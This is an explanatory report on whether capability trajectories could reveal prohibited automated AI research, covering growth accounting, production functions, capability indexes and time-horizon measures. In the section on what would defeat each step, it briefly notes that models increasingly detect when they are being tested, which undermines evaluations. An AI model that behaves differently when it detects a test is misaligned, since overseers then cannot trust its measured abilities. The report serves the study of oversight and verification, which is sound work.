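# Capability Trajectories as Indirect Evidence of Prohibited Automated AI Research

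## Restrictions on automated AI research and why a monitor would look at results

In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the research and engineering that improves AI systems. Several leading AI companies are openly working towards it. Since 2025, some researchers, company employees and executives have proposed restricting or slowing it, mostly because they fear that AI would otherwise improve faster than people can understand or control it.

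States and companies will want to know whether their competitors comply with any such restriction, but research is hard to observe directly. A monitor could instead look at results. If a party's models improve faster than expected from its computing power and staff, prohibited research by AI systems is one possible cause.

### What makes AI systems better

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set automatically during training. Progress depends mainly on compute, algorithms and data, the three inputs that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) distinguishes. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Specialised chips supply it, and people in the field often express a stock of chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Algorithms are the methods used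 to design the network, train it and spread the work over many chips. Data is what the model learns from. Researchers are also an input, but they act through the others by thinking of changes to the methods or data, testing them in experiments and keeping what works.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that gives the same capability for less compute. It has been fast. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. To combine this gain with the gain from using more chips, analysts speak of effective compute:

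effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained through algorithmic progress

A developer that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as last year's, gets roughly the model that 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have produced last year. So a developer can build more capable models without acquiring more chips, and an outsider who only counts chips will miss the improvement.

### AI systems as researchers

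AI systems already do part of this work. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far AI research had been automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments should get compute, and engineers' tasks, such as coding an experiment and debugging it. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with the engineering. One company employee had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Researchers also often used new models in their own work before the company released them, which makes progress harder to follow from outside.

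A year later there was also evidence on the scientists' side. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, described a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. One project with two people for comparison is thin evidence, but it is consistent with Anthropic's engineering tests, in which its models now clearly outperform people at speeding up model training under a fixed time limit. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028.

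Toner and colleagues give two reasons to limit automated AI research. As AI systems take over more of the research, people can understand and check less of how the next model was made. Faster progress also leaves everyone less time to notice and prepare for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. In the most troubling scenario, better models do better research, which yields better models, until capabilities grow extremely quickly inside a company while outsiders see little.

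Not everyone expects this. The workshop's participants were roughly split between those who expected rapid progress towards high degrees of automation and those who expected a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, takes the growing share of code that AI writes as a sign that the technology is helpful and sees no real cause for concern. This dispute matters much more for how urgent a restriction is than for whether anyone could verify it.

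### What people have proposed

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as does Barnett. Much of the literature on verifying a halt therefore comes from people who support one.

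The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. The draft would also restrict research, largely because efficiency gains would weaken the compute limits. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and the run will then need no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the compute required 7.2-fold, or about two years' worth of average progress. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

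In July 2026 employees of the leading companies asked for something weaker. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories, more than 1,300 by IFP's count, include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. They want the ability to slow down, but leave open whether and when to use it. IFP found "pacing" too vague to act on and suggested a conditional version, in which policymakers would specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to safety research or to applying existing AI.

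Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made a different kind of proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. Developers would compare their models on a shared measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. They would also commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone (central passage reproduced in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called on AI labs to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

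In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this argument into five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. The limit would require developers to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

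Whether a capability measurement is direct evidence of a violation depends on what a proposal limits. OpenAI's limit applies to the model, so a developer whose model crosses it has broken the rule no matter who did the research, and the measurement is direct evidence. The draft treaty's research restrictions and the waiting period apply to how a model is developed. Two models can be equally capable even if one was developed in a permitted way and the other in a prohibited way, so testing a finished model supports only an inference about how it was developed.

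### What is in force

As of early December 2026, no treaty or US statute restricts automated AI research. The nearest thing to a common commitment is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed at the White House in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms in part as "police yourselves". Amodei mentions steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents between the two governments that the draft treaty depends on, but a hotline provides much less than mutual inspection would.

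Legislation in the United States has largely stalled. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that this could change once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future ones, a period that may grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh adds. These commitments are voluntary, and no other party has agreed to a matching rule. The measurements of rapid progress at Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 can therefore be used to test the method, but not to show that either company broke an agreement.

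### Why research is harder to observe than training

A large training run is conspicuous because it takes thousands of expensive chips. Scher and colleagues think a coalition could find most of these chips through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections. But research may need very few chips.

Barnett tried to measure how little compute this research needs. The study catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. All were used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their direct predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to add up the compute behind every model its researchers had trained, and noted the hardware. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed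 of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. Either a cap of eight H100s or a cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Scher, who relies on this result, puts the cap on operations at around 10²¹ FLOP and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

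The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. It also exempts training runs below 10²² FLOP from approval. About half of the innovations would have fallen well below either limit. The research would still be illegal, but a monitor would not detect it through the chip controls.

The finding may overstate how easy it would be to hide research. Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in successful papers, and a group looking for one good idea will usually test many bad ones. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so pushing the frontier takes bigger tests, which are easier to detect, and few of the original papers included them. Compute requirements are also rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold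 a year, and if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s. However, Barnett left out the later stages of training, which may need less compute to improve, and researchers under a cap would presumably learn to use less compute. I think the figure of eight chips is a fair guide to the compute it has taken to find an idea, but not to how much is needed to prove that idea on a frontier model.

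While people still do much of the research, a monitor can also watch the researchers. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people do work that matters at the frontier, which is few enough to interview. Automation weakens this approach because anyone who holds a capable model can copy it at will, and a copy is much harder to detect than a scientist. Once AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project no longer needs experts, though it still needs chips.

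### Looking at results instead

An idea worked out on hidden chips is of little use until someone trains a model with it, and anyone with access to that model can test what it can do. Under an agreement, each party would report its declared inputs (its computing power, staff and permitted use of AI) to a verifying body, which could be an international agency or another party. The verifying body would test the party's successive models and plot their measured ability over time as a capability trajectory. It would then compare the trajectory with a baseline, the rate of improvement it expects from a compliant party with those inputs. The baseline is close to zero under a complete halt, so almost any improvement needs explaining. Compliant parties keep improving under a pacing scheme, so someone has to estimate how fast.

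Scher lists evaluating models "to detect unexplained capability gains" among 28 ways to verify research restrictions. It ranks eleventh of the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations in an informal ordering by cost and benefit, while whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and automated monitoring of code and AI use come out strongest. Scher considers it useful where a verifying body can see little of AI development, for instance because political will is lacking, and treats a surprising result only as a reason to investigate further.

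## The inference stated exactly: what an unexplained gain is

An unexplained gain is the part of a party's measured improvement that exceeds its baseline. To get from such a gain to a violation, a verifying body has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The party's capability rose at a measured rate.
2. Its declared inputs account for at most a lower rate.
3. No permitted or unrelated cause explains the difference.
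4. So prohibited research probably took place.

Anthropic already applies a rule of nearly this form to itself. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the company's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic has full access to its own records when judging whether it has crossed the threshold, but a verifying body would have to make that judgment from outside, about a party that may have reasons to mislead it.

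### What would defeat each step

The measured rate may be wrong. A developer can inflate it by training on material close to the test questions, or depress it by withholding its best model. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Scher points out that no current evaluation techniques handle this well. An inflated score can make a compliant party look guilty, and a depressed one hides a real gain.

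The ceiling on what declared inputs can explain may be too low. Researchers have no strong basis for predicting what capabilities a given combination of compute, data and methods will produce, so the verifying body has to estimate the ceiling from past experience, and a lucky idea can produce a gain above it. If a compliant party's staff discovered something as valuable as the transformer, that party would look like a violator.

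Ruling out other causes is only as reliable as the list of alternatives considered. The party may have copied a rival's model, only now applied research that it did before the restriction began, or used undeclared chips. Using undeclared chips breaks the reporting rules but is not automated research, so the verifying body could correctly conclude that a party cheated but misidentify how. A subtler alternative is permitted AI use. If the rules let researchers use AI to debug code, each new model makes the same hours of debugging more productive, and progress speeds up without anyone breaking a rule.

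Even when all of this holds, whether "probably" is justified in the conclusion depends on how likely a violation seemed beforehand. Suppose a violator is four times as likely as a compliant party to show a gain of a certain size, and the verifying body had put the chance of a violation at 10%. After seeing the gain, it should raise that estimate to about 31%. That is a good reason to look further, but the party is still probably compliant.

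### Growth accounting and the residual

Logarithms turn the product that defines effective compute into a sum:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency

Here "growth" means the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so a tripling counts as 1.1. Suppose a party triples its training compute in a year, and the verifying body expects the party's staff to triple algorithmic efficiency. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, estimates that compute is currently tripling each year. The baseline is then 2.2, or a ninefold rise in effective compute. If tests show that the party's models improved as much as they would have from a 20-fold rise, measured growth is 3.0. The unexplained gain is the difference of 0.8, or a factor of about 2.2.

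This number is a residual, which is what remains after the verifying body subtracts everything it knows how to count. Economists have used a similar one since 1957, when Robert Solow subtracted the contribution of capital from the growth of American output per hour and attributed the remainder, which was most of the growth, to technical change. The remainder also contained every input he had not measured and every error in those he had. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similarly large remainder a year earlier, called it a measure of our ignorance. In 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches argued that better measurement of capital and labour would remove most of it. An unexplained gain has the same weakness, because underestimating a party's chips raises it just as much as the party using prohibited help to train a smarter model.

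Better declarations would shrink the residual. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose figures that developers could report, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, how the company divides its compute between uses, and capital's share of research spending. They suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is an early example of voluntary reporting. It covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company allocates compute.

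A single total for compute would not be enough. Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI explain that before the final training run, developers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Compute for the final run raises effective compute directly, whereas experiment compute raises it by helping researchers find better methods. A party could therefore change its pace of progress by moving chips from one use to the other, without changing its declared total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats data and inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, as separate inputs that can limit progress. The two-term sum has no separate term for either, so changes in them also end up in the residual.

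The sum also assumes that compute and algorithms contribute separately, which is only approximately true. Many methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for mixture of experts, a network design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The design might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a verifying body measured efficiency in the small run, a compliant party that scaled up an old method would show an unexplained 3.6-fold gain. Davidson guesses that AI companies remeasure their algorithmic progress every few months, which would keep such errors small. A verifying body could do the same only if the party let it train models with the party's methods at several scales.

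### How much a faster researcher adds

The accounts give the size of a gain but not the amount of prohibited research that it takes to produce one. For that one needs a production function, an equation that relates output to inputs. In the simplest version, research labour and experiment compute contribute equally to algorithmic progress:

pace of algorithmic progress = constant × √(research labour) × √(experiment compute)

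Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by √2, or about 1.4, because there are no extra chips for testing the extra ideas.

Algorithmic progress is also only a part of all progress. Assume that it makes up half, and that training compute supplies the other half and keeps growing as before. Then, with the baseline set at 1:

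overall pace = ½ + ½ × √(speed-up of research labour)

If AI doubles research labour, the overall pace rises to only about 1.2 times its original level. Quadrupling labour raises it to 1.5 times, and doubling the pace takes nine times the labour. The effect is small because labour enters the calculation as a square root and accounts for only half of the pace, with training compute accounting for the other half.

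Cotra works backwards from a doubled overall pace. Algorithmic innovations, which Anthropic has called compute multipliers, would then have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times faster, because growth in training compute contributes no extra speed. The formula gives 3 if half of all progress is algorithmic and 2.5 if two-thirds is. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. Squaring this gives a labour speed-up of roughly 4 to 9 times. The lower end is generous, since fourfold labour doubles the overall pace only if nearly all progress is algorithmic or if something besides AI supplied part of the acceleration.

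Diminishing returns raise the figure, because each innovation takes more work than the last. A faster pace uses up the easy innovations sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to hold that pace. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up needed after several months of fast progress at about 10 times, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. Staff at Anthropic informally report about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people judge their own productivity poorly. In a METR experiment that Kwa recalls, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

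Diminishing returns also affect how a violation appears in the capability trend. If a party makes its researchers four times as fast but adds no further speedup, progress jumps at first and then slows as the easy ideas run out. Eventually the pace returns to what ordinary growth in staff and compute can sustain, though the party stays ahead by a fixed amount. The violation has to keep growing to change the trend's slope permanently.

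In these calculations, "ten times" means that every researcher lives through ten days for each day in the outside world, as Cotra describes it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this serial labour acceleration and distinguishes it from hiring more people, which helps much less. A violator that runs thousands of copies of a model gets something in between, because the copies may think faster than people but also get in each other's way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this interference with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When it is below 1, parallel efforts partly duplicate each other, and doubling research output less than doubles the rate of progress. Even a verifying body that managed to count the illegal copies would therefore overestimate the gain if it treated each copy as a full extra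 researcher.

Anthropic's code output illustrates how a large change in research can produce a much smaller change in results. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, and gets a labour speed-up of √8, or about 2.8. Under the formula above, this would raise the overall pace of progress by only about a third. Even 2.8 may be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job, or if people now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up is about 2.5.

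The results depend heavily on the exact exponents. Redwood Research gives labour an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5 and attributes two-thirds of progress to algorithms. Fourfold labour then raises the overall pace 1.75 times, and doubling the pace takes about 5.3-fold labour. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the pace would take about 21-fold labour with the first and 3.7-fold with the second, nearly a sixfold difference. Published estimates vary about as much. Redwood Research reads a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI development, as requiring about 8-fold labour. Anthropic has implied something like 40-fold, though Redwood Research suspects that this figure rests on a loosely defined staff survey.

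In all of these estimates, labour has to speed up much more than overall progress does. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI currently speeds up progress 1.7 times, which they consider a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times more productive. Under the simple formula, that speedup in progress corresponds to nearly sixfold labour. A large violation can therefore have only a small effect on overall progress. A verifying body that raised the alarm only when the pace of progress doubled, the level in Anthropic's threshold, would miss a party that had made its researchers eight times as fast. For the same reason, an ordinary-looking trajectory is poor evidence that a party complied.

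### How far compute limits research

The square roots are an assumption about how easily extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a party with plenty of AI researchers can manage with few chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour without compute can raise progress only up to a limit. The Cobb-Douglas form is the boundary case, σ = 1.

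Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so they could look at how strongly the firms shifted from people to chips. In their basic model the shift was strong, and the estimate of σ was 2.58. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and these experiments become more expensive as the models grow. When they replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

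Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is correct, and their data are weak. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they applied one ratio to every firm and year, taken from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so their second model in effect assumes that this number never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

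*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that compute limits research less than economic data from other industries suggest. Those data imply that unlimited research labour could speed up algorithmic progress by at most 2 to 100 times. At the figure for American manufacturing, σ = 0.7, the ceiling is about 6. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. Unlimited expert labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones, which has no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The manufacturing estimates also come from small changes in the mix of workers and machines, and they cover the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer or faster.

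The dispute is largely about whether experiments have to be near the frontier. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments at any fixed level of capability, so Forethought does not regard the supply of experiments as fixed. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms also enlarge the frontier models, and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Forethought notes, however, that this number fell substantially over the previous ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. This seems the stronger argument, since it uses evidence from the whole field rather than a ratio taken from one company. Forethought concludes that σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1.

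The table gives the overall pace of progress for different values of σ, assuming, as before, that half of all progress is algorithmic, that labour and compute start with equal weight, and that experiment compute stays fixed.

| Value of σ | Labour ×2 | Labour ×4 | Labour ×9 | Labour ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, raw compute) | 1.23 | 1.65 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 1.21 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
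| 0.83 (low end of Forethought's range) | 1.20 | 1.45 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 (strong complements) | 1.17 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 (Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a modest violation, the dispute over σ hardly matters, because doubled labour speeds up progress by about a fifth unless labour and experiments are very nearly perfect complements. The rows differ much only once labour grows many times over. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour could not raise the overall pace above 1.5 times the baseline. A verifying body that accepted so low a value and then measured a doubled pace would have to conclude that labour alone did not produce it, and would start looking for hidden chips. If σ is 0.83, the same doubling would imply roughly 12-fold labour, and if σ is 2.58, roughly sixfold.

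The value of σ also determines whether a violation can become self-reinforcing. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments stops this loop unless ideas get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is 1 or above, growth can accelerate without limit, provided ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. A small trace would then grow large, though possibly too late for anyone to act on it.

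Recent experience counts against the lowest values. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a rough doubling in the company's pace of progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers that more labour produced most of this speed-up without compute limiting it, which rules out the strongest bottleneck views. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later.

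The inference assumes that compute growth did not also speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and calculates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Under the production function, if experiment compute triples along with labour, doubling the overall pace takes three times the labour instead of nine. A verifier who overlooked the extra chips would therefore overestimate the labour speed-up by a factor of three. Tadepalli argues from incentives rather than from Anthropic's accounts, but a verifying body with proper declarations of experiment compute would not have to guess how much it had grown.

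### A full halt and a ban on automation alone

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the rule. Under a full halt, the baseline is close to zero, and Scher reasons that an improvement means either the party's compute or its research has advanced. The halt restricts both, so the verifying body can investigate without first working out which one advanced. It also does not need a precise production function, because it only has to distinguish some progress from almost none.

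The baseline would be slightly above zero. Scher's informal guess is that a credible ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If efficiency had been tripling every year, and labour and experiment compute both fell that far, efficiency would still rise by about 1% to 12% a year. Some of that progress could reach parties that obey the rules, for instance through published work. A party could also train a larger model within the permitted limits, and the verifying body would have to subtract the effect. These corrections are small compared with the gain from a secret project with a quarter of the earlier labour and experiment compute, which would raise efficiency by about 32% a year. Detecting that gain would require somebody to test the project's models.

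If only automation is banned, people can still do research, with more colleagues and more chips if they can get them. Capability keeps rising, and the verifying body has to distinguish between two positive growth rates. Suppose again that a compliant party triples both training compute and algorithmic efficiency each year, for a ninefold rise in effective compute. A rival that secretly doubles its research labour with AI would improve efficiency about 4.7-fold and effective compute about 14-fold. After a year, its models would have nearly 1.6 times the effective compute of the compliant party's. This gain is larger than the secret project's gain under the halt, but harder to recognise. If the verifying body cannot rule out that talented people might improve efficiency fivefold in a good year, the rival's trajectory is consistent with compliance.

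AI would also have already sped up progress by the time such a ban began. Suppose the ban takes effect when AI has made research labour four times as productive. Under the simple formula, progress is then running at 1.5 times the rate that people would manage without automation. A party that obeys the ban should slow down by about a third, but a violator can continue at the same pace, so its trajectory would show no trend break. A verifying body that used the recent past as its baseline would see nothing unusual in that trajectory, and might even find the compliant party's sudden slowdown more puzzling.

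## How capability is measured, and how the measures err

To calculate an unexplained gain, a verifying body needs to place very different models on one scale. It could use a capability index, which combines many test scores, a time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can complete, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. These measures can disagree widely. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), but benchmark scores rose a great deal in the same period.

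### Capability indexes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU is saturated, which means it no longer separates the best models from good ones, and a monitor who relied on it would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

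Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around saturation by linking easy benchmarks to harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses their method, which assumes that every score follows one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

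For example, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 4, GPT-4.5 would score 50% and GPT-5 would score σ(4 × 0.56), or 90%. A later model another 0.56 above GPT-5 would score 99%, a gain of only 9 points, although the two steps are equal on the index.

Ho and colleagues estimated C, D and α, which nobody observes directly, by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairings, but models that took both an old test and a new one make the two tests comparable. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch rescales the numbers for its published index.

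The equation assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue, but defend the assumption because the results are useful. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explain 71% of the variation on average. The errors vary by developer. Several of Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models do the reverse. A developer that moved its effort from images to code would therefore score higher on an index made up mostly of coding tests, even if its overall progress had not sped up.

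The choice of tests also affects the result. For example, splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight. Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial summary of the company's documentation. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, so a verifying body should not put a company's internal score and a rival's public one on the same chart.

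Saturation also remains a partial problem, because the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. Scores from better models will later correct the estimate, but a monitor cares most about the newest models, whose position on the index depends on these uncertain benchmarks.

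Tuning a model to the benchmarks inflates its score, so Ho and colleagues left out systems heavily optimised for one benchmark. A verifying body could do the same if it recognised the tuning. A model tuned to two or three tests would stand out because its other scores would be too low for its apparent capability, but one tuned to all the tests would look like a more capable model.

Even an accurate index score is not yet in the unit that the growth accounts use, which is effective compute. Ho and colleagues provide a conversion. Among models trained with the same methods, capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

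C = k × ln(training compute) + constant

Estimates of k, the index gain per e-fold increase in effective compute, were 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20 for three families of Meta's Llama models. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 index units a year, which corresponds to a 16-fold rise in effective compute if k is 0.20 and a 98-fold rise if k is 0.12. A verifying body could therefore measure the index perfectly and still be wrong about the yearly rise in effective compute by a factor of six. It could avoid the conversion by comparing a party's index score with that party's past trend, but it could not then adjust for a change in declared compute.

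### Time horizons

An index score of 2.65 means little on its own. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person with the relevant skills, not how long the AI works.

METR's suite contained 228 software tasks when Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. According to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview with one of the method's developers, choosing which of several files probably contains a password takes a person seconds, and writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal representation of words has been scrambled takes about eight hours. METR usually has about four engineers attempt each task and takes the geometric mean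 of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The horizon is the time at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2 to the power a/b. If a is 3, b is 0.6 and time is in minutes, the horizon is 32 minutes. On tasks four times as long, the same model succeeds 23% of the time.

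These tasks are useful for monitoring AI research because they resemble it. METR chose software partly because skill at it bears on automated AI research, and partly because a program can check the answers. But developers also concentrate on software, and Rein accepts that the horizon may overstate what models can do elsewhere. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of general computer use, found that 44% of the tasks that take a skilled person less than half an hour were hard for AI agents. It concludes that trends from software tasks transfer only partly to other computer work.

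METR's curve also assumes that the difficulty of a task for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 26 models. It was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A small improvement can move a model through the 2-to-30-minute range, which will appear on METR's chart as a burst of progress.

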